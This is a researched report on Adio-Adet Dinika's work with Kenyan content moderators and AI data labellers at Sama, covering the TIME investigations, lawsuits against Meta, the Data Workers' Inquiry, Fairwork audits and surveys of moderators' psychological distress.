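# Adio-Adet Dinika on Kenyan content moderators and outsourced AI data labelling

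## Dinika, the work in Nairobi, and what the press and courts have recorded

Adio-Adet Dinika is a political scientist at the University of Bremen in Germany. He studies the African workers who label data for AI systems and remove banned posts from social media. His doctorate, from the Bremen International Graduate School of Social Sciences (BIGSSS), was on Africa's gig economy. BIGSSS's *Adio-Adet Tichafara Dinika, Ph.D* describes three papers on whether digital work in the region deserves the optimism around it, using Zimbabwe, South Africa and Rwanda as cases. He joined the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as an intern in March 2023 and became a researcher there that November, according to *Adio-Adet Dinika*, his profile page at CAIS. CAIS is a German internet research centre where he held a fellowship in 2024. He also co-leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data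 workers investigate and report on their own workplaces. ZeMKI, the Bremen research centre where he is now a postdoctoral researcher, lists a 2025–2026 AI policy fellowship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and a current project on African AI governance. He is not a neutral party, because during the 2024 fellowship he helped workers who were trying to unionise, connected them with journalists and worked on their advocacy, and he has kept doing so since.

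### The work and the outsourcing chain

Data work is human labour that produces, labels, checks or filters data for AI systems and online platforms. Data labellers tag text, images or video so that a model can learn from them. For example, to build software that recognises hate speech, people must first read thousands of passages and mark the ones that contain it. Content moderators review posts, images and videos and decide whether they break a platform's rules. Workers in either job can spend a full shift on descriptions or images of rape, murder and child abuse. In Nairobi, the same company sold both services.

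That company was Sama, a California-based business process outsourcing (BPO) firm, which employs workers to do tasks for client companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, and OpenAI each contracted with Sama and supplied the material and the rules for judging it. Sama recruited, paid and supervised the workers, and their decisions went back to the client. Sama called this impact sourcing, meaning outsourcing that reduces poverty by hiring disadvantaged people. Its executives often said that poor countries need "work, not aid", and the company claimed to have lifted more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

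On paper, the workers' only employer was Sama, not Meta or OpenAI. However, Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, an investigation for TIME magazine, described moderators who logged into software that Facebook had designed and applied Facebook's policies. Every few months, Facebook employees flew in from Dublin to train them. Five moderators said that Sama managers regularly told workers not to discuss their pay with these visitors. Kenyan courts have since had to consider, broadly, how much of an employer's responsibility follows from this sort of control.

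### TIME's report on Facebook moderation

For the 2022 investigation, Perrigo interviewed more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and read hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. Nearly 200 people worked as moderators in the Nairobi office, which had handled Facebook's moderation for all of sub-Saharan Africa since 2019. According to the payslips, foreign moderators earned around 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($528) a month before tax, including a relocation bonus, or roughly $2.20 an hour after tax. Kenyan moderators, who got no relocation bonus, took home about $1.46 an hour.

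Moderators had to decide on each item in about 50 seconds. Managers moved the target between 36 and 70 seconds depending on workload and staffing. At 50 seconds an item, a moderator logged in for eight hours would review nearly 580 items a day. Moderators also had to make the correct call at least 84% of the time, and a senior reviewer had the final say on what was correct. The software let them blur a video or turn it black and white, but one man said he left those options off because he would lose marks if he misjudged something he couldn't see clearly.

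A Facebook vice-president wrote in 2018 that the company did not require reviewers to evaluate any set number of posts. A 50-second target is not strictly a quota, but the distinction probably made little difference to the moderators being timed. A Meta spokesperson told Perrigo that the company asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need. Meta also said it required its partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support" and audited them.

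Sama said it paid moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage, and three MIT researchers had found in 2021 that average pay at Sama, including benefits, was about 2.5 times the minimum. These figures are consistent with the payslips, but they compare Sama's wages with a local standard, while the moderators compared their pay with that of people doing the same job in other countries. Sama's statement that it capped moderators at 37 hours a week does conflict with a 2019 contract that Perrigo read, which allowed up to 45 hours without extra pay.

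The report also described the case of Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate who answered an advert for Zulu speakers in 2019. By his account, Sama told him what he would be looking at only after he had moved to Kenya and signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids workers to speak about their job, their client or what they saw. That July he and more than 100 colleagues drew up a petition in which they asked for double pay, among other things, and threatened to strike within seven days. Two executives flew in from San Francisco. Several workers said that one of the executives pressed them in one-to-one meetings to take their names off the petition. The group backed down before the deadline.

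Sama fired Motaung in August 2019, while he was preparing the papers to register a union. In the termination letter, Sama accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues, and of putting its relationship with Facebook "at great risk". He called the bullying charge ridiculous. Sama told TIME that there "never was a strike or labor action", which is true only in the narrow sense that the workers gave in before taking any.

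The next day, TIME corrected two details, about vaccines and the cost of home-office furniture, but neither correction concerned pay, targets or Motaung's dismissal. Sama published a rebuttal titled "What TIME got wrong", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists in its file on the case. Two weeks after the investigation, Perrigo (2022) reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* that Sama would nonetheless give every moderator an extra 20,000 shillings ($176) a month, a rise of between 30% and 50%. This brought the lowest-paid moderators up to about $2.20 an hour after tax.

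### TIME's report on OpenAI

The second investigation concerned data labelling. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI needed labelled examples to build an AI system that could detect violent, sexist and racist text. GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words off the internet and tended to produce such text. OpenAI wanted the detector to block it before users saw it and to help clean future training data. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide.

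The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers were split into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo had internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers.

Most of the workers were junior labellers on a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. They took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they beat every target. The senior people who checked their work could reach $2. For comparison, Perrigo gave the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, $1.52 an hour, although that is a statutory rate and so presumably before tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. A Sama spokesperson said the rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders,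 so the gap is not the same as Sama's profit.

Sama disputed other figures too. It put pay at between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs earned the higher amounts. Three workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama said 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and a worker would have around two minutes for each at 250 a shift, compared with nearly eight at 70. All four workers described the counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful, and two said they could only attend in groups. Sama said that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to the detector. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision.

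The arrangement broke down in February 2022. Sama had started a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, and delivered a sample of 1,400 for $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. A billing document marked some of them "C4", OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. According to Sama, OpenAI added instructions about illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted C4 material and had not opened the files. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Neither company said the full $200,000 had been paid, and OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000.

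Four employees said that managers gave them another reason, the Facebook story TIME had published on 14 February. Three days later Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that they would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the dates. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One of them remembered telling management that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

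Perrigo broke both stories, the second in January 2023, two months before Dinika started at DAIR. Dinika's own evidence, including payslips that workers showed him, came later.

### The lawsuits

Motaung sued first, on 10 May 2022. His suit accuses Meta and Sama of violating the Kenyan constitution and alleges forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting, as Perrigo reported in *Meta Accused Of Human Trafficking and Union-Busting in Kenya* (2022). According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, he claims the job adverts did not warn that moderators would have to review extreme content such as beheadings and child abuse. He also complains of poor working conditions and irregular pay. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", and Meta declined to comment directly on the suit.

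The second case is much bigger. It arose from Sama's decision, announced on 10 January 2023, to stop all content moderation and language work and not renew a $3.9 million contract with Facebook. About 200 people in Nairobi stood to lose their jobs. Facebook's moderation went to Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm that, according to Coda Story, had more than 22,000 employees in Africa.

In March 2023 about 185 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. They say that Sama dismissed them because they were organising a union, and that Majorel then refused to consider them for jobs. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records a further allegation that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. The moderators want compensation for low pay and for damage to their mental health, and they later filed diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder to support the mental health claim. ABC News'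 *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, an Associated Press report, put the sum they seek at $1.6 billion. That is more than $8 million each, and is a poor guide to what a Kenyan court would be likely to award.

Sama's explanation for the job losses, given in January 2023, is that it made a strategic decision to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. The group case therefore centres on a factual dispute over why these people lost their jobs, which only a trial on the evidence can settle.

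Most of the litigation so far has been about whether Kenyan courts have power over Meta. Meta argued in both cases that they did not, because it had no operations in the country and did not employ the moderators. In March 2023 the labour court issued an interim order suspending the redundancies, and in April a judge ruled that the court did have jurisdiction. According to an account published by Tech Policy Press, the judge reasoned that Meta had been doing work in Kenya through Sama, which operated there. The same account accuses Sama and Meta of ignoring the interim orders. Settlement talks followed and collapsed in October 2023, according to Jacaranda FM's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*.

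On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the April 2023 ruling. DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) correctly uses "could" in its headline, because the judges decided only that a Kenyan court may try Meta. They did not decide whether Sama sacked people for organising, whether Majorel kept a blacklist, or whether Meta owes anyone money.

Meta has made the same argument, and lost, in a case about hate speech rather than labour. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a petition which alleges that Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts during the Tigray war of 2020–2022. Such posts targeted one petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, three weeks before gunmen killed him. The High Court took jurisdiction because moderators were reviewing Facebook's content at Sama's centre in Nairobi when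 the petitioners filed in December 2022. The moderators' presence in the city therefore helped people who had never worked there to bring a case in Kenya. This case was also still at a preliminary stage in November 2026, with Meta opposing an application to add new evidence.

It is less clear how far the moderators' own case has progressed. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, an automated-looking news feed, carries an undated headline that the Employment and Labour Relations Court has ruled for 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama. The headline alone does not make clear whether this was a judgment on the merits or another procedural win. The ruling does not seem to have ended the matter. In mid-November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on Africa's technology sector, was still calling for compensation for the workers, as Ngugi reported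 in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026). There is also at least one newer suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan subsidiary, which includes allegations of abuse and intimidation, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

OpenAI is not a defendant in any of these suits. Motaung sued Meta and Sama, and The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024) lists the defendants in the group case as Meta and two local contractors. Workers on OpenAI's material did join moderators for Meta and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in May 2023 to form what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union.

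### The liability bill and the end of Sama's Meta contract

The Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that it has effectively taken Meta's side. In late 2024 the Senate took up a bill to amend the country's business laws that would make the outsourcing firm answer for workers' claims and shield the foreign client. The appeal to the government is clear, since a client that faces no lawsuits in Kenya has one less reason to send the work to another country. But the bill would also stop moderators from suing the foreign client in Kenya, which the Court of Appeal had just confirmed they could do. Workers challenged the proposal in 2025.

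After Sama gave up moderation in 2023, it continued to label data for Meta's AI products, WHIO reported, until Meta ended that contract as well. On 16 April 2026 Sama gave notice that it would make 1,108 people in Nairobi redundant. It had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* added that Sama promised the staff counselling and help with the transition. These redundancies are separate from the dismissals in the 2023 lawsuit and affect more than five times as many people.

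The reason Meta left is disputed. Sama's notice cited only the end of the engagement. HapaKenya (2026) linked the departure to mounting legal and regulatory pressure, but inferred this from the timing. The Slop, an anonymous site and a weak source, quotes Meta as saying that Sama did not "meet our standards". The site ties the break to allegations, made a month earlier, that Kenyan annotators had to review footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses showing wearers using the toilet or having sex.

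On 9 November 2026, not long after the contract ended, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating and connected the liquidation with the lawsuits and with Meta. This makes the jurisdiction ruling much more important for the former moderators. The Oversight Lab's complaint, according to Ngugi, is that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work keeps its distance. If the law let the moderators pursue only their direct employer, they would now be claiming against a company in liquidation, alongside its other creditors.

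## Interviews, payslips and workers' own research

Dinika described his interviews in Nairobi in *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in September 2024. Journalists and lawyers had already documented much of the Nairobi story. By then he had spoken to more than 20 workers in Kenya, and the essay recounts the experiences of three of them at length. All three had moderated content for Sama, which stopped doing that work in March 2023, so they were describing past jobs.

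Abrha fled the Ethiopian region of Tigray in February 2021, aged 26, after his town came under fire. Sama needed Tigrinya and Amharic speakers and hired him in Nairobi to moderate posts, mostly from the war he had just escaped. He dreaded finding someone he knew in the material, and eventually he did. He also had to decide whether angry posts by his own people counted as hate speech. After Sama ended his contract, he couldn't find another job in Nairobi and went back to Tigray.

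Kings grew up in Kibera, a Nairobi slum, and was unemployed when Sama hired him as a data labeller. He accepted a promotion to moderator for slightly more money without knowing what the job involved. The content he had to moderate included child sexual abuse material. He told Dinika that the company's mental health support was grossly inadequate. His marriage broke down while he was doing the work.

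Botlhokwa Ranta moved to Kenya from the South African township of Diepkloof on the understanding that Sama would help her bring her child. After she arrived, company representatives offered to cover only part of the cost and to deduct that part from her pay. When her sister died, her boss gave her a few days off but refused to move her to less distressing material, although there was an opening. Later, when her baby daughter was in hospital, she learned that Sama had stopped paying her health insurance contributions soon after she started work, while still deducting money for them from her wages. Payslips and the insurer's records could settle that last allegation, but Dinika does not say whether he saw either.

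Workers also said that supervisors monitored them closely with tracking software and cameras, and sometimes stood and watched. According to Dinika, supervisors checked moderators' faces for "professional" detachment. Workers had one hour a day for meals, rest and the toilet, and had to make up any extra time at the end of the shift.

Meta replied that it requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock on-site support with trained practitioners, and private healthcare from the first day of employment. It also said it offered technical tools to limit exposure to graphic material. This does not really address Kings's complaint that the counsellors provided were ill-equipped. Sama's chief executive had expressed regret about taking the Meta contract. Attempts to get an official meeting with Sama failed, which unofficial sources attributed to the lawsuits, so the essay contains no response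 from Sama to Ranta's allegations.

Testimony like this is good evidence of how a practice affected the person describing it, but not of how many other Sama moderators had the same experience. Dinika does not explain how he found his 20 interviewees or why he chose these three. Many of the workers who spoke to the project insisted on anonymity because they feared legal action, so their accounts are hard for anyone else to check.

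At least one of his general statements looks too strong when applied to Sama. He writes that moderators often have to review hundreds of items an hour. But the 50-second target that TIME reported works out at 72 items an hour, and even the fastest target, 36 seconds, works out at 100.

### Payslips and working hours

In Heavybit's *Ep. #11, Ghost Workers with Adio Dinika of DAIR Institute*, a podcast interview recorded shortly before the Data Workers' Inquiry went public, Dinika said that workers in Kenya had shown him their payslips. He said the pay was lower than the $2 an hour that a press report had given for data workers in Kenya. He did not say how many payslips he saw, which years they covered, or whether he meant pay before or after tax.

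He had also seen a contract for a nine-hour day, including a one-hour break. One worker showed him evidence of working 11 hours, of which the company paid for eight. Managers would say the client needed the work finished, and workers on short contracts did not feel able to refuse.

The unpaid time lowers the hourly rate considerably. At a nominal rate of $2 an hour, eight paid hours would bring in $16, or about $1.45 an hour over an 11-hour day. The 11 hours may have included the break, in which case the worker did ten hours of work and the figure is $1.60. At the $1.46 an hour that TIME calculated for Kenyan moderators, the same 11-hour day would come to about $1.06 an hour. These figures are illustrations, since Dinika had this evidence from one worker and did not say how often such days occurred.

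He also mentioned contracts lasting only two weeks, a finding from the project he was running with the sociologist Milagros Miceli. Workers on these contracts had to wait at the end of each fortnight to hear whether the company would call them back.

In the same interview he said, "I am a researcher, but I'm also an activist." His activism probably affects who brings him payslips, since workers with grievances have more reason to seek out a known activist, but it does not change the numbers on them. He also chose which documents to discuss, and he did not publish them in the essay or the interview.

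### How the Data Workers' Inquiry works

The project with Miceli became the Data Workers' Inquiry. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli explains that she had spent years publishing papers and winning awards for research on data workers, while their conditions stayed the same. She wanted the workers to do the research themselves. In mid-2023 she approached Dinika, then a doctoral student, who helped her turn a rough idea into a draft proposal.

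The Data Workers' Inquiry is modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880, with 100 questions about their daily working lives. Marx held that only the workers could fully describe the conditions they endured, and he hoped that answering would also prepare them for collective action. The Inquiry takes from him the idea that workers are the "epistemic authority" on their own exploitation, meaning that they have the best claim to know about it.

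Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, a 2025 paper, set out the method in four steps:

1. **Recruitment.** The organisers look for data workers who already take some part in organising, and interview them. Those who join sign contracts and discuss the risks. They work 50 to 70 hours over two or three months at €35 an hour, the wage of an entry-level researcher in Germany.
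2. **Training and research.** Each worker gets training in research methods, an adviser from the team and a budget. Workers choose their own questions, then interview or survey their colleagues, whom they can pay for taking part.
3. **Preparing the results.** Workers analyse what they have collected and decide on a format. The team disguises names and voices where necessary, and local lawyers read each piece before publication.
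4. **Publication and action.** The pieces go online under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so that journalists can draw on the evidence without asking the workers to relive it. The team also supports any organising that follows.

At those rates a worker earns between €1,750 and €2,450, several months' wages for a former Sama moderator. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers in ten countries produced 21 pieces, including comics, podcasts, documentaries and written reports. One piece was a zine by Ranta about migrant women who moderated content at Sama, so it overlaps with the Noema essay and isn't a separate confirmation of her story. While working on the zine, she found a group of dismissed workers stranded in Nairobi, and the project helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women to go home.

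The paper argues for workers' authority partly on the grounds that they know how a target or a rule operates on an ordinary shift, while outsourcing and NDAs hide the work from outsiders. Miceli and Dinika's team also consider it unfair to do "parachute" research, in which academics arrive, collect stories and build careers on them. If workers set the questions, the results are more likely to be useful to them.

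This seems right for questions about the work itself, such as what a moderator does when a video doesn't fit the rules. It is weaker for things workers cannot see, like what a client pays or why an executive cancelled a contract. Workers also can't tell from firsthand knowledge of one job how typical that job is. Miceli and colleagues describe problems with the method. They had to step in on structure and copyediting, at the risk of changing what a worker meant to say. One of the worker-researchers turned out to favour neoliberal economics, and the team had to consider whether a method rooted in Marx had room for those views.

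The recruitment rule has a bigger effect on the findings. The organisers require workers to have experience of organising, partly for safety, because those workers know the risks and have networks to fall back on. But the rule also makes it unlikely that someone who quite liked the job, or disliked it and kept quiet, will lead an inquiry.

*Content Moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) shows the strengths and limits of the approach. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan worked as a reporter on The Ethiopian Herald for five years, then moderated Facebook content at Sama for two. She interviewed more than 15 former colleagues, who told her about anxiety, sleeping and eating disorders, drug dependency, and having nobody to turn to once the jobs ended. She wants companies to be open with applicants about what moderation involves, and she wants Meta held accountable for the psychological harm.

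An outside academic would have struggled to get these interviews. Gebrekidan's colleagues had signed secrecy agreements, and they were talking about addiction and self-harm with someone who had shared their shifts and meals. She was also a trained interviewer. However, she knew these people as friends, and she set out to write a "collective message" for all of them, an approach that tends to understate disagreement. In her author's note, she says that Sama laid her off unlawfully for trying to form a union, one of the points disputed in the moderators' lawsuit.

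### Fieldwork at Sama's centres

Researchers outside Dinika's project have studied the same employer. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, visited three Sama centres, two in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda, in April and May 2023 at the invitation of Sama's senior managers. The team, from the universities of Essex and Oxford, was working for Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores companies on how they treat workers. They interviewed 46 people, mostly in company meeting rooms and at the company's invitation, and cross-checked the results with current and former employees they had found without Sama's help.

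By then Sama had closed its moderation business, so this was mainly a study of data labelling. Most workers the team spoke to were on contracts of one or three months, and a few had one-week contracts. Senior managers had told the researchers that most employees might be on yearly contracts. When a project ended, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited for another to start, without pay and sometimes for months.

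The working day ran from eight in the morning to six in the evening with one hour of breaks, which had to include trips to the toilet, as Dinika had heard. Team leaders sometimes kept workers who missed their targets for an extra unpaid hour. That made 11 hours on site, the same as one worker had documented for Dinika. Workers who repeatedly missed their targets could also have to work an unpaid Saturday shift of five or six hours.

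The researchers also checked payslips. One labeller in Kenya had a base salary of 23,805 shillings ($173) a month, or about 90 cents an hour on a 45-hour week. Sama's own estimate of a living wage was 27,469 shillings. A senior manager said that benefits and bonuses brought everybody up to the living wage, but Sama's marketing had presented the living wage as a minimum.

Sama arranged most of the interviews, so any bias would probably favour the company, which makes the complaints more convincing. The team also recorded that some workers had used their wages to pay off debts or continue their education, and that those who had worked elsewhere in the industry thought Sama was one of the better employers. Muldoon and colleagues report that after seeing the preliminary findings, the company raised base pay to its living-wage figure, made 12 months the standard contract and stopped using screen-monitoring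 software. As a result, Fairwork's score for Sama rose from 0 to 5 out of 10. That score and the article are based on the same fieldwork, so they should count as one source.

Two years later the score had fallen to 3. Fairwork (2025) interviewed 32 workers for its follow-up assessment and reached most of them through unions, worker organisations and a public call on social media, so this time the sample was probably biased towards people with complaints. Workers again reported unpaid overtime, for instance to correct tasks or attend meetings, and unpaid periods waiting for work. Because the two samples produced the same complaints despite their opposite biases, together they support Dinika's account better than either would alone.

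The lower score may reflect stricter scoring rather than worse conditions. In 2023 Fairwork gave some credit for promises, but in 2025 it counted only policies and improvements it could confirm. It lacked evidence for seven of Sama's 24 commitments. A missing point means only that Fairwork could not establish compliance. Some conditions did improve. Contracts now lasted as long as the projects they covered, and Sama made or promised another 22 changes during the assessment. Its new minimum salary in Kenya was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, which is still less than $2 an hour for full-time work.

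Neither study shows what proportion of workers did unpaid overtime or sat on the bench. Fairwork wanted to survey the whole of Sama, which had more than 3,000 workers in Kenya in 2025, but Sama refused permission and would not let the researchers visit its sites. Sama is now in liquidation, so such a survey is probably no longer possible.

### Contracts and secrecy agreements

Both Fairwork studies came too late to observe content moderation. The best documents on it come from Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), who helped five former workers use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, and it can cover people outside Europe if the organisation operates in Europe. Sama had an office in the Netherlands, and three of the five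 workers had worked for Teleperformance, the Paris-based company that now owns Majorel.

Both companies at first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the GDPR. After several months of requests, four of the workers obtained a contract or a letter of appointment, and the two from Sama also got their NDAs. They had not received copies of these agreements when they signed them.

The Sama papers closely match earlier reporting. The salary was 40,000 shillings plus a 20,000 allowance, matching the 60,000 total TIME had found on foreign moderators' payslips. Staff had to work beyond the standard 45 hours when necessary, without extra pay. One Sama moderator had two one-year renewals, then one for a week and one for three months. The paper's results section labels this person as a Teleperformance worker, apparently by mistake, but the discussion makes clear that the employer was Sama. Nobody outside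 Dinika's project seems to have documented a two-week contract, but the one-week renewal makes it plausible.

One worker at Teleperformance had a contract as a Swahili customer service representative and was told during hiring that the job would be translation. The work was actually content moderation. Ranta and Kings had also found that a job at Sama was not what they expected, but in the Teleperformance case the company's own paperwork gives a job title that doesn't match the work.

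Tighanimine and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not claim that five people are representative. The study is also not fully independent of Dinika's circle. All five worker co-authors sit on the steering committee of the African Content Moderators Union, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), and four are also listed as authors on the Data Workers' Inquiry website. These ties matter less than they would for interviews, because the companies wrote the contracts and supplied the copies. But the workers chose which files to share, and some were incomplete. Teleperformance told one of the workers that it deletes attendance records and performance reviews 12 to 20 months after a worker leaves the system, so later requests will recover less.

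The NDAs help explain why so many of the people who spoke to Dinika's project wanted anonymity. They define confidential information to include information about employees and the company's operations, which could cover a moderator's own hours and targets. Sama could ask a court to stop somebody from speaking, as well as claim money. The duty of secrecy lasts five years after the job ends, so a moderator with this agreement who left in March 2023 is bound until March 2028, though a court could find the duty unenforceable or the liquidators might not pursue it.

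## Surveys and medical findings on psychological harm

Many of the moderators who spoke to Dinika and his colleagues described lasting psychological harm, but a few dozen interviews cannot show how common such harm is. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Beyond Content Exposure*, a survey of 134 current and former moderators across Africa. Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota and DAIR, led the study, and its nine authors included Dinika, Miceli and Gebrekidan. The paper appeared at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

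The researchers distributed flyers in moderators' online groups, with help from members, and paid each respondent $15. They discarded 14 responses completed in under five minutes. This left 49 former Meta moderators, 34 former TikTok moderators, 44 current TikTok moderators and seven people who worked on other platforms. Abdelkadir then interviewed 15 of them.

The survey used two standard questionnaires. CORE-10 measures psychological distress with ten questions about the past week, such as how often the person has felt tense, anxious or nervous. Each answer scores 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 40. CORC's *core measurement tools* treats 11 or more as clinically significant distress, 20 to 24 as moderate to severe, and 25 or more as severe.

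SWEMWBS measures mental well-being over the past two weeks with seven statements, such as "I've been feeling optimistic about the future". Scores run from 7 to 35, and here a higher score is better. The UK average is 23.5, according to the University of Warwick's *How it works*. A score of 19.5 or less counts as low well-being, and 18 or less suggests probable depression, though the university warns that the scale was not designed to screen for mental illness. Neither questionnaire can diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

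### The scores

The average CORE-10 score was 21.9. Seventy-four people (55%) were in moderate-to-severe or severe distress, and 48 of them were in the severe range. Nine scored 10 or less. The average well-being score was 19.8, and 52% of respondents scored 18 or less.

The paper reports that 78% of Meta moderators were in moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 47% of TikTok moderators. The TikTok figure covers only former moderators (16 of 34), and including current moderators lowers it to 38%. If 47% applied to all 78 TikTok respondents, about 37 of them would be in this range. Together with the 38 from Meta, that would make 75 people, one more than the total in this range for the whole survey.

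| Group | People | Average CORE-10 score | Scored 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Everyone, including seven from other platforms | 134 | 21.9 | 55% |

The mislabelled figure makes the comparison between platforms fairer, because everyone in the Meta group was also a former moderator. The Meta group's average was still almost five points higher.

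This gap disappears in the paper's regression, which estimates how each factor relates to distress while holding the others constant. After adjustment, TikTok moderators scored only 0.6 points lower than Meta moderators, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the survey neither shows nor rules out that moderating for Meta is worse in itself. The regression also held constant whether people were taking drugs or medication for their mental health. People taking them scored seven points higher, and they made up 46% of the Meta group but only about 15% of former TikTok moderators. If work for Meta led people to take them, holding that factor constant would hide some of the harm.

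The content itself was still linked to distress. Respondents rated how often they saw distressing material on a seven-step scale, from rarely to multiple times a day, and each step up was associated with about 0.9 more points of distress, a difference of more than five points between the two ends of the scale. The paper's title is fair if "beyond" means "in addition to". The regression did not include pay, work permits, NDAs or the quality of counselling, so the case that these add to the distress rests mainly on the interviews.

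### Former and current moderators

Former TikTok moderators scored 3.9 points higher on CORE-10 than current ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.035). Their well-being was also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.11). Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that the job causes long-term trauma, which they call "permanent" in one heading.

A survey that questions each person only once cannot show whether the work does lasting damage. It may, but losing a job is also distressing, and the moderators who were suffering most may have been more likely to leave.

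The regression suggests that unemployment explains a good deal of the gap. After adjusting for the other factors, former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not, and current moderators scored 3.7 points lower than the jobless group. People who had left and found another job were therefore about as distressed as people who were still moderating. The number of months since leaving made no clear difference. Severe distress also makes it harder to find a job, so distress could have caused some of the unemployment.

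Selective leaving is a less convincing explanation for the Meta group. Nearly 63% of them stopped moderating in 2023, when Sama closed its moderation business and dismissed people regardless of their health. Their high scores long after stopping are probably the survey's best evidence of lasting distress. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators for comparison, because journalists had recently revealed the location of Meta's secret new site and the moderators there might have been under close scrutiny.

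Respondents also chose to take part, and the researchers found them through groups linked to the moderators' union. This may have attracted people with complaints. But NDAs and the warning that the questions could bring back bad experiences may have kept some people away.

A better way to study long-term effects is to follow the same people from their first weeks in the job. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, did this with 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that also employed the researchers. None of the moderators were in Africa. TaskUs screened applicants psychologically, told them what the work involved and gave them paid time for resilience training. Secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, did not rise significantly over the first 11 to 16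 months. But only 131 people had final-stage results, and Savio and colleagues could not tell whether the others had quit, started too recently or ignored the survey. If the worst affected had quit, the results would understate the harm.

### Comparison with moderators elsewhere

The claim that African moderators are worse off than those in other regions depends on a comparison with a separate study. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 moderators at one company serving the entertainment industry. These moderators had an average CORE-10 score of 10.69, about half the African average.

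The two groups differ in more than location. Most of the African respondents had left moderation, while everyone in the other sample was still working in it. Spence and DeMarco reached their respondents through the employer and got an excellent response rate of about 80% of the company's moderators, although some people may have been wary of a link that came from work. Among Spence and DeMarco's respondents, 29% saw distressing content every day, whereas 66% of the African respondents saw it multiple times a day.

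A fairer comparison uses only the current TikTok moderators, who averaged 17.2. Exposure probably explains some of the remaining gap. Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure went with about 4.5 more points of distress than less frequent exposure, which implies an average of roughly 14 for the people in their sample who were exposed daily. On this rough calculation, working conditions, differences in recruitment and all other factors would account for only about three of the original 11 points. Well-being scores were nearly the same, at 21.9 for current TikTok moderators and 22.66 for the international sample.

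Abdelkadir and colleagues attribute the difference between regions to weak labour protection and to African governments' eagerness to attract outsourcing firms. That may well be part of the explanation, but neither survey tested it.

### How working conditions add to the distress

The 15 interviewees were split evenly among current TikTok, former TikTok and former Meta moderators. Abdelkadir chose them partly for the detail in their survey answers, so they probably had more to say than the average respondent.

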